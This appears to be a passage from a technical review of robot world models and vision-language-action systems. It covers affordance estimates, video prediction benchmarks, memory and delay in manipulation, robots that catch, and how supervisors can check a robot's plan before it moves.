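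On active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a 96 percent success rate. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the workflow. So some part of the system has to register how much of the job is done, even if the model that moves the hands does not.

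DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, so the uncertainty in the success rate is unknown. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 99 percent, whereas 960 successes out of 1,000 would narrow the range to roughly 95 to 97 percent. What counts as one success also matters, because a robot that places each bracket correctly 96 percent of the time will fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two times in three.

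The factory result is also weak evidence of how the model would handle new tasks. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of additional training greatly improved the model and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the 1.5 model separate progress scores for different kinds of novelty. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when only the appearance of things changed, 0.70 on new tasks, and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its movements. The type of hand also matters. eesel's *Gemini Robotics 2* quotes DeepMind's figures for the model released in July 2026, which scored 89.6 percent on a precise insertion task with a two-fingered gripper but only 40 percent on a ziplock bag with a humanlike hand.

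### Probing a vision-language-action model

Anyone can download OpenVLA, a model of the same general kind as RT-2, so researchers outside the companies could look for representations in it. In 2025 Hong Lu, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues trained probes on its layers while it worked on simulated tabletop tasks. From most layers, the probes identified how objects were arranged and what the arm was doing with more than 90 percent accuracy. But the objects were in view, so the network might only have been passing on information from the image.

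Marco Molinari and colleagues looked for prediction in the same model that year. They encoded successive camera images as lists of numbers and tested whether a probe could recover the difference between them from the network's activity. Probes on the inner layers did better than probes on the image encoding alone, which the researchers took as evidence of an internal world model. A simpler explanation is that the probes picked up the movement the network was about to output, which largely determines how the picture of the arm will change. They could then predict much of the change between images even if the network had no information about what would happen to the bowl.

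Bear Häon, Claire Tomlin and colleagues altered the internal activity of OpenVLA and a version of π0. They found directions in this activity that correspond to ideas such as "fast" and "up". Strengthening these directions while the robot was working changed how the arm moved, in simulation and on a real arm. So the networks do use this activity, but it concerns how the arm moves rather than the state of the table.

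None of these studies changed the bowl's position in the network's internal record to check whether the hand then reached for bare table. The bowl would have to be hidden during such a test, because otherwise the next camera image could correct the error in a fraction of a second. So far, there is moderate evidence that vision-language-action models represent the present scene, but only weak evidence that they predict what their actions do to objects. The evidence for prediction is stronger for the Sokoban player, which changed its route when researchers changed its plan.

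### Estimating which skills will work

A language model that has never controlled a robot will suggest a vacuum cleaner for a spilled drink even if there is none in the building. Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google and Everyday Robots addressed this problem in 2022 with SayCan, which gave "affordance" its current meaning in robot learning. Their robot had a list of 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". At each step it chose the skill with the highest value of

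p(skill is useful | instruction, steps so far) × p(skill will succeed | current situation).

The language model supplied the left-hand factor. For skills such as picking things up, a *value function* supplied the right-hand factor. This network had learned from practice to predict from the camera image whether an attempt would succeed, and the team called its output an affordance.

Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. When it reaches one, the chance of picking it up rises, and the robot chooses that action instead.

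Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a sensible series of skills for 84 percent of them and carried it out successfully for 74 percent. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the value functions, the language model chose a sensible series for only 67 percent of the instructions in the mock kitchen. The value functions therefore improved the plans, but in many of the real-kitchen failures the robot had a sensible plan and failed to carry it out.

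Later systems express affordances as places in an image. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) presents a model that plans a task, estimates progress and calls on a vision-language-action model to make the movements. According to Briefly's *DeepMind Release Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for Embodied Reasoning*, the planning model can point, on request, to any object "you can pick up", taking size, weight and affordances into account. In ReKep, a 2024 method, vision and language models mark points on objects and specify how the points must line up, such as a spout above a cup. An optimiser then finds suitable arm movements.

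### Are these Gibson's affordances?

In some respects SayCan is surprisingly close to Gibson's account. Its two factors separate what is possible from what is wanted, as Gibson did with the postbox. Its estimates depend on the robot's body and abilities, since a robot with a clumsier hand would have failed more often during training and so learned lower values. The value function also estimates the chance of success directly from the image, without building a three-dimensional model of the sponge.

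However, SayCan's affordance is a number inside a computer, not a fact about a sponge and a hand, as it would be for Gibson. If someone glues the sponge to the counter, Gibson's affordance disappears, but SayCan's number may stay at 0.9. The number stands for the robot's chance of success, the robot uses it to choose actions for that reason, and it can be wrong, so it is a representation by the definition used here. *Affordance estimate* would be a clearer name for it.

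An ecological psychologist could reply that a misleading sponge is no worse than a closed glass door that someone mistakes for an open doorway, and that the value function is just a detector attuned to graspability. But SayCan has a separate estimate, though nobody knows whether human perceivers have one. An engineer can set the sponge's value to zero and the robot will do something else, even with a sponge in plain view. Whether the image specifies graspability in Gibson's sense is a different question, because the value function can work from a correlation that merely held in practice.

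The estimate is also a prediction about the robot's own action, but it covers only whether the action will succeed, not where the sponge will end up or what the robot could do next with one hand full. SayCan leaves the order of the steps to the language model, which has learned from text that people find a sponge before they wipe but has no way to infer that a full hand cannot open a drawer.

It is unclear whose affordances a pointing model identifies. In Warren's stair experiment, tall and short people disagreed about which steps they could climb. Likewise, a model that perceives affordances for a particular robot should mark different objects in the same photograph for a small arm than for a large one. If it marks the same objects for both, it has learned what people generally pick up.

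### Predicting the scene, then deriving the movement

A vision-language-action model has to produce the right movement for a task it has never practised, and recordings of robots are scarce. Videos of people and objects are plentiful. Engineers have therefore built *world-action models*, which learn to predict the coming scene as well as the movement. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, relates the two designs through a joint probability. If h is what the robot has seen and done so far, g the task, a the next movement and o′ the next image, then

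p(a, o′ | h, g) = p(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a)

and also

p(a, o′ | h, g) = p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′, g).

In the upper line, p(a | h, g) is a direct policy and p(o′ | h, a) predicts what a given movement will do. In the lower line, p(o′ | h, g) predicts what the robot will see if the task goes ahead, and the remaining factor, which engineers call *inverse dynamics*, gives the movement that leads there.

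Many world-action models follow the lower line and predict how the scene will change before choosing a movement. This makes them world models in the broad sense, but unlike the chess planner, they do not on their own predict the consequences of alternative actions. Such a model might predict a drawer sliding open without being able to compare pushing with pulling.

*Zero-WAM* (2026) argues for this design on the grounds that direct policies have done badly on tasks missing from their training, whereas accurate movements can be recovered from future video if the video is right. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested that condition in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* They trained an inverse-dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot recordings, froze it, and gave it videos from different sources showing tasks it had not been trained on. The model converted each video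 into movements, which a simulated robot carried out. Since only the source of the video changed, any drop in success had to come from the video.

| Source of the movements | LIBERO, average success | RoboTwin, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded movements, replayed | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| Recorded video | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| Video predicted by Cosmos | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Video predicted by WAN2.2 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
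| Cosmos after extra training | 51.7% | 36.4% |
| WAN2.2 after extra training | 47.0% | 40.4% |

LIBERO and RoboTwin are simulated benchmarks. The LIBERO percentages are consistent with its usual 500 attempts in each of four groups of tasks, which would mean Cosmos succeeded about 7 times in 2,000. Even when it predicted 50 videos for each attempt, at least one worked in only 5.9 percent of attempts. The videos looked plausible overall, but the models had used their capacity on the background. The gripper often looked flat, or its fingers were in impossible positions.

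The extra training penalised errors according to their effect on movement. Zhao and colleagues passed each predicted image through the frozen inverse-dynamics model and compared the resulting movement with the one recovered from the real image and the one the robot had actually made. The penalty was now tiny for a wrongly coloured wall but large for a gripper a centimetre out of place. The improvement shows that the models had been able to learn the details relevant to movement, but that ordinary video training had not indicated which details those were.

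The same inverse-dynamics model was used for both training and evaluation, so the videos might have become readable only to it. Results from complete world-action models help address this concern, because these models select movements by their own means. LingBot-VA was trained on LIBERO in ordinary conditions, then tested with altered lighting, backgrounds, layouts and camera positions. The extra training raised its success rate in these altered conditions from 35.1 to 47.2 percent. It also raised FastWAM's from 51.5 to 55.9 percent, even though FastWAM never generates a future image when it acts. FastWAM learns useful internal features by predicting the scene, and the resulting robot works more like a direct policy.

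### When a missed grasp looks like a success

Other world models take the movement as input and predict the video that should follow. Engineers hope to use them to test policies without wearing out robots, to produce training data and to plan. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked how well seven such models match reality. They recorded 335 episodes in which two types of robot, or human hands, picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. Each model received the opening image and the complete series of movements, and had to generate the rest of the video. In the episodes that people controlled, which lasted about two minutes, roughly 40 percent of attempts failed, so a model could not do well by always showing success.

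All the models predicted the arm much better than the object. For the first 30 seconds with the AgiBot G2 robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for keeping the arm in the right place and 45.4 for the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one example, the real gripper closed beside a piece of fruit, but the predicted gripper lifted it. In another, the predicted arm followed the real one closely but left open a drawer that the real robot had shut.

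The gap makes sense because the movements in the input nearly determine where the arm will be, while the fruit's path depends on a few millimetres of contact. In this report's terms, these systems are good forward models of the robot's own body but poor world models of what it touches. Gibson's followers would also notice that the weakness is in the part that matters for an affordance.

Errors also build up, because each model continues from its own earlier images. Cosmos 3's overall score on the AgiBot robot fell from 54.0 for the first 30 seconds to 26.6 for complete episodes. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell only from 73.9 to 63.3, but it had been trained on data from a closely related robot. Its lead shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8 on a less familiar one. An AI model judged the outcomes, and for each measure the scores agreed with people's preferences in about nine comparisons out of ten.

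Mistaken successes are a particular problem for testing policies because they can make the worse policy look better. Suppose policy A succeeds 60 percent of the time and its failures are near misses, three-quarters of which the world model shows as successes. In the model, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Policy B succeeds 70 percent of the time but its failures miss by a wide margin, so the model shows only a tenth of them as successes, for an apparent success rate of 73 percent. A policy trained inside the model might even learn to produce near misses. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns of such shortcuts and recommends that a model also indicate when its prediction for an action is unreliable.

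Other benchmarks have found similar faults. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot seems to put toast into a toaster while several slices merge into one lump. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converted generated videos into movements and ran those movements in simulation. On six tasks, four video models' success rates ranged from 0 to 40 percent, and none ever turned off a tap, assembled a burger or folded clothes.

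### Comparing the designs fairly

A fair comparison would give a direct policy and a world model the same robot data, the same earlier training and similar computing power. Few experiments come close. In 2022 Philipp Wu, Danijar Hafner and colleagues compared methods with at least the same amount of robot experience. Their method, DayDreamer, learned a world model from a robot's attempts and trained a policy on the model's predictions. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour. In the same time, a model-free method learned to roll over but not to stand. After eight hours, a robot arm using DayDreamer could move about 2.5 objects a minute between bins, while two model-free methods failed at the task. But on a simple navigation task with a small rolling robot, a model-free method did about as well as DayDreamer.

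DayDreamer is good evidence that a world model can help a robot learn more from limited experience, but it doesn't show that the robot needs to predict when it acts. After training, its policy chooses each movement without predicting the results, though it still relies on the model's running estimate of the current situation.

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) does predict while acting. It was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a photograph of the goal, it predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring the scene closest to the photograph, and repeats the process. In two laboratories it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent for Octo, a direct policy. Octo was trained on more robot data but far less video, so the comparison does not isolate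 the effect of planning. The planner also needed photographs of intermediate steps and took about 16 seconds over each movement, so Brooks's complaint about slow robots still partly applies.

*WorldSketch* (2026) reports a larger difference between methods that work without practice on the task. Its robot, which planned with a rough model of the task, failed in 18 of 180 episodes. ReKep failed in 85 of 90, and two methods in which a language model writes the robot's program failed in 82 and 60 of 90. A wrong model of the task caused 78 percent of ReKep's failures but only 2 of WorldSketch's 18. In one of those two, the system mistook a coffee machine's lid for its start button. Most of the other 16 occurred during execution, even though the model was correct. None of the rival methods was a trained vision-language-action model, so the study compares ways of planning but doesn't test whether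 planning beats a direct policy.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison also used unequal amounts of data. Their teacher model was trained on 9,637 hours of robot recordings, and some of that knowledge passed to the models it trained. When they used a teacher trained on 3,500 hours or less, LingBot-VA did worse than with no teacher. Better scene predictions probably helped, but part of the gain must be due to the additional data.

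### What a working robot can show

If a robot can sort brackets, its design and training are sufficient for that task, but a different design might also work. On LIBERO's familiar tasks, LingBot-VA succeeds 98.5 percent of the time and FastWAM 97.6 percent, although only LingBot-VA generates future scenes as it works. The theorem that general agents contain world models does not help to choose between the two designs, because it applies to agents with a far wider range of goals.

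A robot policy's success also does not show that animals perceive in the same way. People usually control the robots in the training recordings, and they have already seen which part of a mug to hold and which objects to leave alone. A policy that imitates them learns from the results of human perception, so its success cannot explain how people came to perceive those affordances. An infant also learns by watching, but it has to find out what it can grip by trying, and it often fails.

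Moving the camera in the altered version of LIBERO reduced LingBot-VA's success rate to 9.5 percent and FastWAM's to 16.4 percent. People can still pick up a cup when they crouch, lean or stand on a box, so these networks had not learned to use the kind of invariant that Gibson had in mind. On new tasks, Zhao and colleagues' inverse-dynamics model succeeded in 29.2 percent of attempts when it described movements by where they appeared in the image and how depth changed, but in none when it used positions in the room. That favours a description relative to the viewer, but the model still needs the camera's exact calibration to turn its output into movement.

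Experimenters could give robots the tests that psychologists devised for people. For example, they could raise the floor under a gap to see whether a robot's judgment of what it can pass through shifts with eye height, as people's judgments did in Warren and Whang's study. A robot that made the same mistakes as people would be a much better candidate for a model of human perception than one that only put the brackets in the right box.

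## Choosing what an agent senses, stores and predicts

An engineer who only wants a useful robot doesn't have to settle whether it perceives as people do, but must still decide what it should measure, store and predict. Sensors add cost and weight, stored information goes out of date, and predictions take computing time and can be wrong.

A hypothetical household robot is 60 centimetres wide and has a camera 1.2 metres above the floor. It has to drive through an 80-centimetre doorway, catch a soft ball tossed from 4 metres away, and later fetch a mug from the kitchen. Five conditions determine how much of this it can do using only current sensory information.

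### Sensing delay

Suppose the robot acts on each image 200 milliseconds after the camera takes it. In that time, a ball travelling at 5 metres a second moves 5 × 0.2 = 1 metre. The delay causes no such trouble at the doorway, because a robot moving at half a metre a second gets only 10 centimetres closer to the door. If its heading is 5 degrees off, it drifts less than a centimetre sideways, and it has 10 centimetres to spare on each side. It can steer by the latest image and slow down if the gap is tight.

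The robot could add the missing metre of travel to the position where it saw the ball, but the estimate would still be about 20 centimetres too high, because gravity pulls the ball ½gt² below a straight line. A forecast of where the ball will land stays accurate for longer, because the landing place doesn't change as the ball moves. Delay alone doesn't rule out online control, though. Höfer and colleagues' simulated fielders coped with a 200-millisecond delay, but their fly balls stayed up for several seconds. Here the same delay takes up a quarter of a 0.8-second toss.

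The effect of a delay also depends on how precisely the robot has to hit its target. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, ran vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks with moving targets. One model, π0.5, had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres a second. It succeeded 71.5 percent of the time when its decisions took no time, but only 40.5 percent when each took 100 milliseconds. Success at grasping a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5 to 74 percent. When the target hardly moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

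Some of the loss came from acting on old images and some from standing still while the network computed. Together, these acted like an increase in the target's speed by a factor of roughly

λ = 1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + bw.

Here s is the average age of the image behind each movement, s₀ is that age without delay, w is the number of waiting steps per step of movement, and a and b are constants for each model and task. For π0.5 and the plate, both constants are about a third. The 100-millisecond delay doubled the average age of the image and added two waiting steps to every five of movement, so λ was about 1.46. With the delay, the plate was as hard to hit as one moving at 14.6 centimetres a second without it.

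Two remedies worked without any prediction of the target. The first was to let the arm keep moving while the network computed, which raised π0.5's success at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5 to 81.5 percent with a 200-millisecond delay. The second was to make a new decision at every step. With a 50-millisecond delay, this got the bowl onto a faster plate 70 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent with no delay but a decision only every fifth step.

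Engineers should try such remedies first. Prediction is worth adding when the delay is long, as when the network runs on a distant server, or when the target is as fast as the ball. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes a forward model that predicts what the robot will observe when its next movement begins, using an old image and the movements the robot is already committed to.

### Loss of view

As the robot enters the doorway, the door frame leaves its forward camera's view. The robot could remember the frame's position for a second, but a cheap distance sensor on each side would serve the same purpose, and its readings could not go out of date.

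If the robot's own arm hides the ball for a tenth of a second, the ball travels half a metre unseen, so the robot needs a running estimate of the ball's motion. *Co-DRIS* (2026) reports a catching test in which half the observations were missing. A policy that used raw observations succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 36.3 percent for one with a moving average and 44.4 percent for one with a learned running estimate.

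The mug is harder, because nothing the robot can sense from the living room reveals where it is. In *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026) devised six tasks of this kind in a simulated kitchen. In one, the robot moves a cup to a tray and later has to put it back where it stood. In another, it closes a drawer, carries an apple to the far end of the counter, and then has to reopen the same drawer. A version of π0.5 without memory succeeded in 1.8 percent of all trials, and HAMLET, the best of five models with memory, in 10.7 percent. On the cup task, their success rates were 7 and 30 percent. No model completed the drawer task. Many failures involved clumsy grasps and cabinets that stayed shut, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model has poor memory.

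More training data doesn't make up for a lack of memory when two situations look identical but require different actions, because a policy that sees only the current image can't tell them apart. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), a policy with memory improved from 42 to 94 percent when the number of demonstrations rose from 80 to 320, while a policy that used only the current image fluctuated between 26 and 56 percent.

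Sometimes the robot can look instead of remembering. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, found that leading vision-language-action models did much worse when something hid the objects they needed. To address this, they used a network that generates the view from a second angle. But a generated view is a guess, and a robot that has time would do better to move its head. The robot in *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) scans the room with a movable camera and stores what lies in each direction.

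### Systematic error in the model

Suppose the soft ball slows by 1 metre per second every second, and the robot's model ignores this. With t seconds of flight left, the forecast is wrong by ½t² metres, which is 32 centimetres at the moment of release and 4.5 centimetres with 0.3 seconds to go. A robot that keeps updating its forecast will end up nearly right, but by then its arm may not have time to reach the ball.

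One solution is a control rule that doesn't need the missing quantity, like the angular rules for fly balls, although these are more sensitive to random noise. Another is a better early forecast. *OIPP* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that missed some objects when it used a general flight predictor but caught them when it used one that adapted to each object. The real-world test covered only four objects.

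A map can also stay wrong. If someone has moved the mug, a robot that relies on the mug's stored location will miss it on every attempt. The robot should use the stored location to decide where to look and the current image to decide where to reach.

### Range and length of goals

The doorway and ball tasks each have a single goal, so a fixed rule may be enough for each. A fetching robot may be asked for any object from any room. In a house with ten rooms, a robot that stores routes needs to know which door to take first for each of 90 pairs of start and destination. A robot that stores a graph needs only the doorways, perhaps twelve, and can search for a route. If someone locks a door, the robot with the graph changes one entry, while the robot with stored routes has a wrong instruction for every route that used that door. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about general agents also suggests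 that an agent with many goals needs a model of its environment.

A robot searching for something also needs a record of where it has looked. In another of Volovikov and colleagues' tasks, the robot looks for a can in five closed compartments and fails if it reopens one it has already inspected. HAMLET succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model without memory.

Ordinary failures also add up over long tasks. If fetching the mug takes ten stages and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the robot completes the whole job only about 60 percent of the time. Prediction helps if an early choice spoils a later stage, as when the robot fills its only hand and then reaches a closed door. If the stages fail independently, a better gripper would help more than prediction.

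### The cost of an irreversible mistake

Online control works by correcting errors, so it suits mistakes that the robot can correct. Suppose that pausing for 2 seconds to predict the result of a movement cut the chance of an accident from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. The pause would be worthwhile if avoiding an accident were worth more than 2/0.0045, or about 440, seconds of the robot's time. Avoiding a scuffed door frame is probably worth less than that, but avoiding a fall down the stairs is worth far more.

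The prediction must also account for what the robot doesn't know. *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2018) describes a robot on a row of five squares, with its goal on the third and lava on the fifth. The robot thinks it is on the first, second or fourth square, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A robot that acts on its best guess, the second square, moves right, and enters the lava if it is really on the fourth. A safer policy is to move left three times, which leads to the first square from any of the three, and then right twice. This policy needs no sensing, but finding it requires a model of what each move does.

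For the household robot, the five conditions divide the work like this:

| Task | Current sensing is enough for | Memory or prediction is necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | Steering between the sides | The robot's own width, or the matching fraction of camera height |
| Catch | Late corrections of the hand, if the delay is short | The ball's motion during gaps, and its landing place if the delay is a large part of the flight |
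| Fetch | Crossing a room, and grasping a mug in view | Where the mug was, how the rooms connect, and what a step near the stairs would lead to |

### Storing only what the task needs

The lava policy came out of a general method for deciding what a controller should keep track of. Pacelli and Majumdar start from the full state x of the robot and its surroundings, and look for a smaller set of task-relevant variables x̃ and a policy that uses only these. They choose both to minimise

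Σₜ [ E(costₜ) + (1/β) I(xₜ ; x̃ₜ) ],

where I is the amount of information that the variables carry about the full state, and 1/β acts as its price. When information is cheap, the controller keeps anything that improves its performance. As the price rises, it drops whatever helps least. Engineers call this an information bottleneck.

The motivating example is the fielder who watches one angle instead of predicting the ball's flight. In simulation, the method controlled a one-legged hopper that had to travel 3.2 metres in three hops. Four numbers describe the hopper at each landing, and the method reduced them to one. When the sensor noise differed from what the designers assumed, a standard controller that estimated all four numbers quickly got worse, while the controller that used one number remained reliable.

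For the hopper, one well-chosen quantity did better than a full description, which Gibson's followers could take as support. But the computer needed a model of the hopper's dynamics to find that quantity, so much of the modelling has moved from the robot to the designer. The finished controller also predicts how the quantity will change, then corrects the prediction with a sensor reading.

An agent can safely leave information out only when its task is known in advance. A doorway controller can ignore the colour of everything in the kitchen, but a robot that may have to fetch "the blue mug" cannot. *Remember what you did?* supports choosing what to store by the task as well, because the memory that guided actions best was not the one that best reconstructed the past.

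### World models learned by acting

Pezzulo and colleagues propose instead that an agent should find out what to represent by acting. They call a world model *grounded* if the agent acquired it through its own interaction with the world. They argue that most vision-language-action models develop in the wrong order. Engineers start with a network trained on text and add images and movements later, whereas people handle breakable things before they learn the word "fragile".

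An agent built on their principles would choose its experiences partly by how much it expected to learn from them. It would predict the sensory results of its own movements, so that it could tell whether it or somebody else had pushed a mug along the counter. It would judge outcomes by internal needs, as an animal does when it regulates hunger, and would acquire language last.

Pezzulo and colleagues do not test the proposal on a robot. They say they do not know which features of brains are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that passive and active learning may lead to similar representations of some things, such as space. DayDreamer's walking robot shows that learning a model from one's own attempts can work on a small scale. But falling down stairs could damage a robot, so someone has to supply its knowledge of stairs or let it learn about them in simulation.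 Internal needs seem the least attractive part of the proposal for a household robot, because its owner only wants it to fetch the mug.

### Robots that catch

Catching is the part of the job for which methods have been compared on physical robots. In *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning*, Abeyruwan, Bewley and colleagues (2023) tested two controllers on the same robot, an arm on a sliding rail with a lacrosse net for a hand. A machine 3.9 metres away threw balls at a horizontal speed of 4.5 metres a second, so the robot had less than a second to respond.

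The first controller was a planner. It forecast the ball's path from Newtonian physics, then searched for a time and place to catch the ball and for joint movements that would get the net there, facing the right way. It revised the plan repeatedly during the flight, taking about 43 milliseconds each time. The second was a small neural network with 3,255 adjustable numbers, which turned recent joint positions and a forecast of the ball's path into joint speeds in about 7 milliseconds. After training in simulation, it needed 40 rounds of 30 real throws to match the planner.

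Both controllers caught about 80 to 85 percent of the machine's throws. When people threw the balls by hand, the planner caught 68.9 percent of 196 throws and the network caught 2 percent of 150. The network also did much worse when the machine threw more slowly. It made every catch in a right-hand posture, probably because 60 percent of the training throws went to the right.

Both controllers received a forecast, so this result doesn't show that prediction is better than direct control. The planner could compute how to move its joints for a new path. The network had the same kind of information about the ball but had learned to use it only for throws like the machine's.

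Later robots have used such different hands, cameras and objects that their scores are hard to compare. In *CushionCatch* (2024), a robot that planned from a predicted path used a container to catch 75 of 81 valid throws made by hand. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) reports that a learned reactive policy caught balls on a plate in 68 percent of trials, while a hand-written rule that followed the ball's estimated velocity rarely succeeded.

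*Catch, Throw, Repeat* (2026) calls accurate prediction of the flight essential, except when a robot catches its own precise throws. In *Catch It All!*, Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026) describe a possible counterexample. They fitted a commercial humanoid robot with a fingered hand and one camera, and trained a network to control the arm and hand from the last second of observations, without a separate trajectory predictor. The robot caught 38.9 percent of underhand tosses and 36.1 percent of overhand ones, using objects it had not trained on, such as plush toys and a bag of crisps. The network may have learned to predict the flight from that second of observations, and only examining its internal workings could show whether it did.

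Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of inputs in *Spatiotemporal Agility*. They trained a four-legged robot to catch balls in a basket on its back. In simulation, a policy that received the predicted landing point and time caught 86.7 percent of balls landing within half a metre and 35.6 percent of those landing 1 to 2 metres away. A policy that received the ball's current position and velocity caught 18.3 and 2.2 percent at the same distances. A few lines of code can calculate the landing point from position and velocity, but the second policy had not learned the necessary physics in training.

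### Finding out what a finished robot relies on

The hand throws were in effect a psychological experiment, because they distinguished between two explanations that both fit the machine's throws. Experimenters can run such tests on purpose by adapting four designs from research on people and animals.

The first is to change the body. Suppose the household robot accepts gaps as narrow as 70 centimetres, or 0.58 of its camera height. Raising the camera to 1.5 metres doesn't make the robot wider, but if the robot relies on that ratio, it will now require 87.5 centimetres and won't enter the doorway. If it measures the gap with a depth sensor instead, it will drive through as before. A wider bumper tests the opposite case, because it changes the robot's width without changing the camera's view.

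Experimenters can also test memory by hiding the target, but they have to vary what the robot should remember. In the drawer task, HAMLET mostly opened the bottom drawer, whichever drawer had been open at the start. If only the bottom drawer had been tested, HAMLET could have appeared to remember which drawer had been open.

Gravity is easy to alter in a simulator. If it is 10 percent stronger, the tossed ball falls an extra 31 centimetres in 0.8 seconds. A controller that assumes Earth's gravity will at first aim too high, much as Aguado and López-Moliner's runners seemed to overestimate flight times. Abeyruwan's network gets its forecast from a separate program, so the experimenter should alter that forecast instead and see whether the arm follows it.

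In the fourth design, experimenters edit a decoded state. They could find the activity that encodes the mug's position, change it to encode the counter instead of the table, and shut the usual door.

| Change | What the robot does | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Wider bumper | Refuses narrow gaps at once | It senses its present width or has access to it |
| | Refuses them after a few scrapes | It recalibrates from feedback |
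| | Keeps scraping | Training fixed its limit |
| Hidden, moved mug | Goes to wherever the mug last stood | It stores the location |
| | Goes to the same place every time | It has a habit |
| Stronger gravity | Aims too high | It relies on a familiar value of gravity |
| | Aims correctly from the start | It uses a pattern that does not depend on gravity, or has estimated the new value |
| Edited mug position | Finds a new way to the counter | It uses the state as a record of where the mug is |
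| | Moves clumsily | The activity matters, but its meaning remains open |

None of these results would justify saying that the robot "understands" kitchens. If it went to the edited location by a new route, that would support the narrower claim that it stores the mug's location and can use it to choose a path. To show that it understands what a mug is for, the robot would have to treat a cracked mug differently when someone asks for tea, and do so with mugs and requests unlike those in its training. Failures need the same care, because a robot that never reaches the drawer may still remember which one to open.

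### Checking a plan before the robot moves

An explicit model lets a supervisor read its forecast before anything happens, which behavioural tests cannot do. Abeyruwan's planner has to specify where and when it will catch the ball, and it rejects plans that exceed the joints' position, speed and acceleration limits. Another program could check the arm's planned path against the positions of people in the room. The learned network outputs only the next joint speeds, 75 times a second, so a supervisor reading its output sees about 13 milliseconds ahead. When the network was training on the real robot, the engineers could penalise it only after a movement had exceeded the limits and frozen the hardware.

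The forecast is useful only if it covers what matters. A planner that models only the ball and the arm will predict a safe catch even as a child runs in from the side. The learned video models in *WorldOracle* also showed some failed grasps as successes, and a model that errs towards success will predict good outcomes for actions that a supervisor should stop. Richens and colleagues' theorem allows even a very capable agent's model to miss rare accidents.

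A readable model may also have little influence on what the robot does. If a network produces a forecast for the supervisor but doesn't use it to choose movements, the forecast can be accurate for months and then diverge from the action. Engineers can test for this by editing the forecast and checking whether the movement changes. A forecast that the arm will sweep across the table at 2 metres a second also doesn't indicate whether this is dangerous, so someone has to specify which outcomes the supervisor should block.

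For these reasons, a robot with a good world model still needs a stop that doesn't depend on it. A simple reflex like the one in Brooks's robot Allen would also protect the child the planner left out, if a sensor faces the right way and the arm can stop in time.
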